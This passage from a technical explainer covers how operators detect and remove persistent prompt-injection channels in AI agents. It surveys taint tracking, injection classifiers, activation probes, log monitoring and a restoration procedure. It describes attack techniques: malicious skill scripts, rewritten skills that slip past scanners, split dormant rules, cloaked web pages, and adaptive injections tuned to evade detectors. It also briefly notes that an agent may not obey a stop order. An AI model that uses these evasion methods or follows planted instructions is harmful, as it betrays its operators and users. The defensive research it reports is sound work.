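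The operator can add the missing check by having its software hash the whole description at approval, including the notes on each parameter, where an attacker can also hide instructions. The software hashes the description again at every connection and blocks the tool if the hash has changed. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists a scanner, MCP-Scan, that enforces pinning of trusted tools. A matching hash doesn't show that the tool itself is unchanged, because the server can run new code behind the old description.

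A skill's hash has to cover its scripts as well as its instructions. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 with skills whose text contained harmful instructions, and the agent carried them out in only 3.3% of cases. When the harmful part was in a script, the attack worked every time, because the agent ran the script without reading it.

Someone also has to review the first version of a skill. Hermes Agent, another framework that Zhang and colleagues tested, scans new skills with more than 65 rules. It blocked the original AgentWorm skills, but three rewritten versions passed without warnings and succeeded in 57% of trials.

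### Checking stored text before the model reads it again

Some hostile text will still get into storage. Checking stored text for suspicious wording before the agent rereads it is unreliable, because an attacker can split an attack across two messages, neither of which looks very suspicious alone. In Matsuoka's Order 66 scenario, one message plants a dormant rule and another triggers it.

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, relies on the order of events instead. For an attack to persist, the agent has to write untrusted text to a store, later read it back and then do something risky:

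$$\text{untrusted write} \rightarrow \text{read by the model} \rightarrow \text{risky action}$$

The software marks a file as tainted if its content came from outside, or if the agent wrote it after reading untrusted text. It does not load a tainted file into the model's context while the agent can take risky actions, such as sending messages or changing memory. An ordinary program may still read the file if it returns only limited output, such as an error code.

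When a model first reads a web page or email, there is no earlier write for the software to block. The software lets the model read the text, but then blocks risky actions or requires approval for them. The model can't remove the taint itself, which takes a fresh context or an outside check, such as a person's approval.

Suppose an agent reads a hostile page on Monday and saves a summary, which the software marks as tainted because it came from an untrusted source. When the agent's heartbeat (its scheduled run) tries to load the summary on Tuesday, the software detects the mark and blocks it. The model never sees the instruction, even if its wording looks harmless.

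Zha and Wang first showed attacks spreading through three agents in a row on each of their three frameworks, and once across different frameworks, with no human help after the first message. They then tested RTW-A on only one framework. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated on that framework, and the agent could still answer requests, read files, update memory and send authorised messages. They don't report the number of trials, the rate of wrongly blocked actions or the slowdown, so the test is evidence that the design can work but little evidence of how well it would work in daily use.

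They also prove that no attack can complete the sequence if the software controls every read and every risky action and never loses a label. These conditions are hard to meet. For example, an agent with an unrestricted shell could copy a tainted file to a new name, and the proof would no longer apply if the software didn't track the copy.

### What agents lose when they can't write their own memory

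An assistant is more useful if it learns its owner's preferences, but a strict rule against unapproved memory changes can stop most of that learning. Wang and colleagues instructed OpenClaw to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Across four models, the success rate of malicious writes fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details, fell by 93%. The test measured whether the agent changed the file, so some of the lost updates might have gone through if an owner had been there to approve them.

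Motwani's enforced labels disrupted normal work much less. With no attacker present, the models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100%. The user had to answer a question or give confirmation the first time the agent needed each outside fact for an action. There were 15 such facts and 105 requests with a known answer, which accounts for the missing 14%. After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. The number of interruptions therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not how often it uses them. A real user who didn't know the supplier's correct bank account would need more time than the simulated one.

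Poor bookkeeping increases the burden on the user. When the software merged trusted and untrusted entries, the user's own answers became untrusted and eventually expired. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then asked the user 130 questions, 55 of them about details the user had already supplied. Keeping the two kinds of entry separate solved this.

RTW-A rules out free-form memory. Software can check a structured entry such as a contact's phone number against a fixed format, but it can't do the same for a note such as "check the calendar before suggesting a meeting". That note is useful, but it has the same form as a planted instruction, so the owner would have to add it to the startup file. An agent that pays invoices could work within these limits, but a personal assistant would lose much of what people want from it.

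## Detecting a hidden instruction channel and restoring the system

Some planted instructions will get past the limits on fetching and storage, so an operator also needs a way to detect and remove a working channel. The operator has to look for evidence in what the agent fetched, what it did next and what it saved, because the weights haven't changed.

### Signs in the logs

The most direct sign of a hidden instruction channel is an agent that keeps requesting one address unrelated to its tasks. To detect this, the operator needs a log of every outgoing request that records the time, the full address, the agent and its current task. The fetch tool should produce this log, because web connections are normally encrypted and network equipment can record only the site's name.

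An agent on a timer makes requests at regular intervals. The ratio $\sigma/\mu$ measures this regularity, where $\mu$ is the average gap between visits and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The ratio is about 1 for visits at random times and 0 for a strict timer. An agent that checks a page every 30 minutes, give or take three minutes, has a ratio of about 0.1 and makes 48 visits a day, so it stands out within a day. An agent that checks once a week leaves four or five visits a month, which is too few to show a pattern.

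The contact is also hard to spot on popular sites such as GitHub, which many uncompromised agents read all day. In the 2024 attack on ChatGPT, the model opened a new numbered page each time, so no address repeated. The operator can detect both tricks more reliably by recording where the agent got each address. If the address was in the user's message or a list of search results, the visit is probably legitimate. If it came from a saved note or a scheduled task that nobody remembers approving, even one visit is worth investigating. The operator should also record the origin of searches, because an attacker can plant a search phrase instead of an address.

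The operator can also save the text of each page as the model received it. At 20 KB a page, a million fetches a day produce 20 GB of text. A changed page means little by itself, since prices and news change constantly, but a page that contains a new set of tasks at each visit is suspicious. The saved copies are even more useful in an investigation, because the attacker may have emptied the live page by then.

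A server can send one page to agents and another to people, for example by recognising the agent's software or network address. To check, the operator can fetch the page again with an ordinary browser on another network and compare the two versions. Many differences will be harmless, because honest sites also vary their pages by country or block automated visitors. If the server sends each instruction only once, the second fetch will miss it. An attacker who hides instructions on a popular site usually can't use either method, because someone else controls the server.

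The operator needs both a screenshot of the page and the text the model received to find text that people can't see. White text on a white background appears in the model's text but not in the screenshot. The same is true of menus that open on a click and labels for blind users, so the operator should look for hidden instructions among the differences. This comparison doesn't detect instructions that the attacker writes in plain view.

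Unexplained changes in stored files are probably the best sign of a lasting channel, because the instruction to check the channel again has to be saved somewhere, no matter how rarely the agent makes contact or which site it uses. Software can detect changes by hashing the startup files, schedules, skills and tool descriptions every few minutes, and can record which session made each change and what the agent had just read. This works poorly for free-form memory, which changes all day.

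Embrace The Red recommends this kind of file monitoring, along with logs of prompts and reasoning, because it is otherwise extremely difficult to tell why an agent acted as it did. The logs should include scheduled runs that end without a message to the user, because Agent Commander hid its work in such runs.

### Classifiers that read the text

An injection classifier is usually a small language model that estimates the probability that a passage contains an attack. Developers train it on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks or flags any passage that scores above it.

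These classifiers often do very well on test data that resembles their training data. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector with an F1 above 0.98 that still flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security topics. Shire and Kim chose those texts to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but an agent that reads security news would often encounter similar texts. When they trained detectors on harmless examples that looked like attacks, false alarms nearly disappeared on similar examples, but most remained on texts from public collections.

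Detectors can also miss attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three widely used detectors from two vendors, setting each threshold to give about 1% false alarms on simple harmless prompts. On other kinds of text, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. They gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less, so slightly lower thresholds would not have caught most of them.

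All three detectors missed harmless-sounding instructions that were placed inside documents and changed the model's behaviour, such as an order to answer in code or in another language. Biswas traced this to the detectors' reliance on harmful wording. This makes a hidden instruction channel harder to detect, because an instruction to read a certain page every morning also sounds harmless.

### Comparing the model's activity before and after reading

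Another kind of detector measures how the model reacts to a document. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Get my drift?*, records the model's internal activity at the last token twice, once after the model has read the user's task and once after it has read the task and the document. Call the two lists of numbers $h_{\text{task}}$ and $h_{\text{both}}$. A simple classifier with trained values $w$ and $b$ turns the difference into a probability that the document has added a new task:

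$$\Delta = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{task}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\Delta+b)}}$$

Real models have thousands of these numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let $h_{\text{task}}=(2,1)$, $w=(0,2)$ and $b=-3$. A harmless document that moves the activity to $(2.3, 1.1)$ gives $\Delta=(0.3,0.1)$ and a probability of 6%. A document with an injected task that moves it to $(2.2, 4)$ gives $\Delta=(0.2,3)$ and a probability of 95%.

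TaskTracker is designed to flag any instruction the model seems ready to follow, harmless or not, so it is better suited to detecting a hidden instruction channel than a search for harmful words is. On six models, it gave a poisoned document a higher score than a clean one more than 99% of the time (a measure called AUC, for which random guessing gives 50%). The test included jailbreaks and malicious requests, which were absent from its training data. TaskTracker needs access to the model's internal values, so customers of a closed model can't run it themselves.

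A high score of this kind can be misleading. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a detector trained on screenshots with and without a malicious banner, which it separated almost perfectly. But it gave similar scores to banners of the same size filled with gibberish, so it may mostly have learned to detect banners. The study covered one model and only 20 test runs, but anyone buying such a detector could ask for the same comparison.

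A detector's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, disguised attacks by replacing letters with similar-looking digits. In a 36-layer model, a detector on the first layer caught 13% of these attacks and one on layer 24 caught all of them. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding a request to classify the input, just before reading the model's activity, raised AUC by up to about four points on attack types left out of training. Meaningless labels worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign".

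### Checking actions against the user's request

An operator can also look for actions that follow a fetch but don't serve the user's request, without analyzing the text itself. This requires a log of the request, every tool call with its arguments, and what each tool returned.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small model to read such logs and mark the step where the injection entered, the steps it hijacked, and any injection the agent resisted. The model reached an F1 of 0.983 and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs. It raised no alarm on the 218 runs where the agent resisted. An operator could use these marks to decide which actions to undo and which web page to stop trusting.

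All the runs were synthetic, though, and none had more than 11 steps. No attacker tried to evade the detector. It also flagged some ordinary browsing, because a web agent often opens unfamiliar sites for good reasons. In a hidden instruction channel, the agent may read the planted text on Monday and act on it in a scheduled run on Tuesday, when there is no user request to compare its actions with. The operator would have to link the two sessions' logs through the file that carried the instruction between them.

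MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool output. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, an instruction in the tool output probably caused it. An attacker can defeat this by telling the agent to ignore the injected instruction whenever its task is to summarise.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of these results come from fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave the attacker a chance to learn. A language model proposed an injection, saw whether it had worked and how suspicious the detector had found it, and then wrote improved versions, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

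| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON seemed to work perfectly against the fixed attack. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence they faced. Many of the winning injections were written like office procedures, such as a step the assistant supposedly had to complete before it could show a list of attendees. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag many real emails.

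The attacker in this test saw the detector's score after each attempt. A real attacker can get the same feedback by downloading an open detector and practising on it, but not if the operator keeps the detector and its scores private. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model now. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector and in 49% with PIGuard.

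Detectors that monitor a model's internal activity have the same weakness. When Wen and colleagues tuned an attack to evade their own detector, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 100% to 48% at a 5% false alarm rate.

Detectors can still make an attacker's work much harder. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people sent attacks to a simulated email assistant, knowing which defences it used. Teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts to beat a text classifier, 159 to beat TaskTracker and 506 to beat a language model acting as judge. Messages that evaded detection were also less effective, with the assistant calling the email tool for only 4% of them, compared with about 19% of those that a detector caught. Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main round achieved everything the attacker wanted.

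### Ten malicious pages among a million

Even a detector that nobody is trying to evade can produce too many alarms to be useful. Suppose an operator's agents fetch 1,000,000 pages a day and 10 are malicious. This is close to the rate of one in 78,000 that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found on the web. The detector catches 99% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

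$$
\begin{aligned}
0.99\times 10 &\approx 10\ \text{true alarms}\\
0.01\times 999{,}990 &\approx 10{,}000\ \text{false alarms}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Checking each alarm for two minutes would take about 330 hours of work a day. This detector's F1 would be 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless pages, but 0.002 on the operator's real traffic.

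The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. The operator would need to test about 300,000 harmless pages without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. Published tests are far smaller. In the email contest, the text classifier raised no false alarms on 1,000 real emails, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million emails.

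Instead of alerting a person, the software could respond to an alarm by blocking outgoing messages and changes to memory for the rest of that session. This would affect about 1% of sessions if each session fetched one page. People could then review only the cases where a second warning sign appears.

### Combining signals

Suppose the operator adds a second detector with the same error rates and investigates only the pages that both flag. If their errors are unrelated, the second wrongly flags 1% of the first one's 10,000 false alarms, which leaves 100. The two together still catch 98% of the malicious pages. But two text classifiers may both flag an article about prompt injection because it contains the word "ignore". If the second also flags half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 remain.

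The same applies to missed attacks. If either detector can raise the alarm, an attack gets through only when both miss it. If their errors were unrelated, detectors that miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks would together miss a share $m_1 m_2$. Real detectors did worse than this in the contest. The text classifier missed 39.6% of the attacks that had triggered the email tool in the main round. TaskTracker missed 23.9% when it ran on the model Phi-3 and 11.9% on Phi-4.

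| Pair | Attacks missed if errors were unrelated | Attacks actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 2.8% | 7.3% |

The two copies of TaskTracker both missed the same attack more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated, presumably because they work the same way. Adding the language model judge, which alone missed 0.6% of attacks, cut the share missed by every detector to 0.2%. That is very good, but unrelated errors would have given 0.007%. When any detector can raise the alarm, their false alarms also add up. At the contest's own settings, which differ from those behind the table, the combined detectors flagged 10% of the 1,000 real emails.

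Combining the three detectors that Biswas tested would help very little against harmless-sounding instructions, since all three missed them. Wen and colleagues found a more promising pair in their internal detector and a text classifier. When they tuned an attack against the internal detector, the share of attacks the classifier caught fell only from 62.5% to 60%. But an attacker could tune against both at once, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well.

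A text detector and a log of file changes should have fewer errors in common than two text detectors. An article about prompt injection may contain every suspicious phrase, but reading it normally gives an agent no reason to edit its own schedule. If such an edit follows one harmless fetch in 1,000, regardless of what the page contains, raising an alarm only when both signs appear would cut 10,000 false alarms to 10. The operator would miss attacks that save nothing, but those can't set up a lasting channel.

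### From symptom to layer

Once an alarm looks real, the operator has to find out what changed. The table gives the most likely place to look first.

| Symptom | Layer probably changed | Does a restart fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| All servers give the same odd answers, and a file's hash differs from the manifest | Weights or another file in the model package | No, the server loads the altered file again |
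| One server fails a replay check, but its files match the manifest | Weights in memory, or serving code | Only if the weights in memory changed, and only until the cause returns |
| The model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears | Chat template, or a backdoor in the approved weights if the template matches | No |
| Every user sees a new tone or policy at the same moment | System prompt or serving settings | No |
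| One user's agent misbehaves, but a new account on the same model doesn't | Saved memory | No |
| The agent contacts an address at set times with no user present | Scheduled tasks or startup file | No |
| The agent starts misusing one outside tool | Tool description | No |
| The agent misbehaves after reading a page but not in the next session | Fetched text only | A new session is enough |

These are starting points, since several layers can produce the same symptom. An attacker may also have changed more than one.

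A restart empties the context and reloads the weights from disk. That repairs a bit flipped in memory, but if a malicious package edited the weights in memory, it will edit them again as soon as the program imports it. Reinstalling the weights doesn't remove a hidden instruction channel, because the attacker never changed the weights. For example, if the attacker planted a line in the agent's list of routine tasks telling it to open the attacker's page, the agent will follow that line the next time it reads the list, and the attacker will regain control.

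### Restoring the system in order

1. Cut the agent's network access and pause its scheduled tasks. The operator should do this from outside the agent, which may not obey an order to stop. Embrace The Red recommends having a kill switch ready. Suspend the agent's credentials at the same moment, because an attacker who has copied a key no longer needs the agent. Leave the machine running for now.
2. Copy the logs, saved pages and stored files to a system the agent can't write to. Hash the weights in memory and list the loaded adapters before anyone shuts the machine down, since that evidence disappears with the power.
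3. Compare the weights, the rest of the model package, the system prompt and the persistent stores with their signed baselines. Memory changes legitimately, so an investigator has to go through its history to find the earliest unexplained entry, then see what the agent had read just before writing it. Search the logs of all other agents for the same address and text.
4. Rebuild from the signed files on a clean machine. If the agent could run commands, the attacker may have installed ordinary malware, and deleting the planted line would not remove it.
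5. Clear the memory, schedules, added skills, retrieval database and saved summaries. The latest backup may contain the planted text, so restore one from before the earliest bad entry, or start empty and add back only facts that someone has reviewed.
6. Replace the credentials. Doing this before the rebuild could hand the new keys to the attacker.
7. Rerun the approval tests. Then show the restored agent the saved hostile page on an isolated machine. If it still obeys, the attacker can get in again the same way, and the operator has to close that route before reconnecting the agent.

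The third step depends on logs that go back far enough. Suppose each contact with the attacker's page has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. It then takes 100 contacts on average to discover the channel, which means about two days for an agent that checks every 30 minutes but more than three months for one that checks daily. In the daily case, the chance that a 90-day log still contains the original injection is

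$$1-0.99^{90}\approx 60\%$$

After reconnecting the agent, the operator should keep the attacker's address blocked and set an alarm for any attempt to reach it. An attempt would mean a copy of the instruction has survived. The alarm has to stay on longer than the gap between the agent's earlier contacts, because an agent told to check once a month could look clean for weeks.
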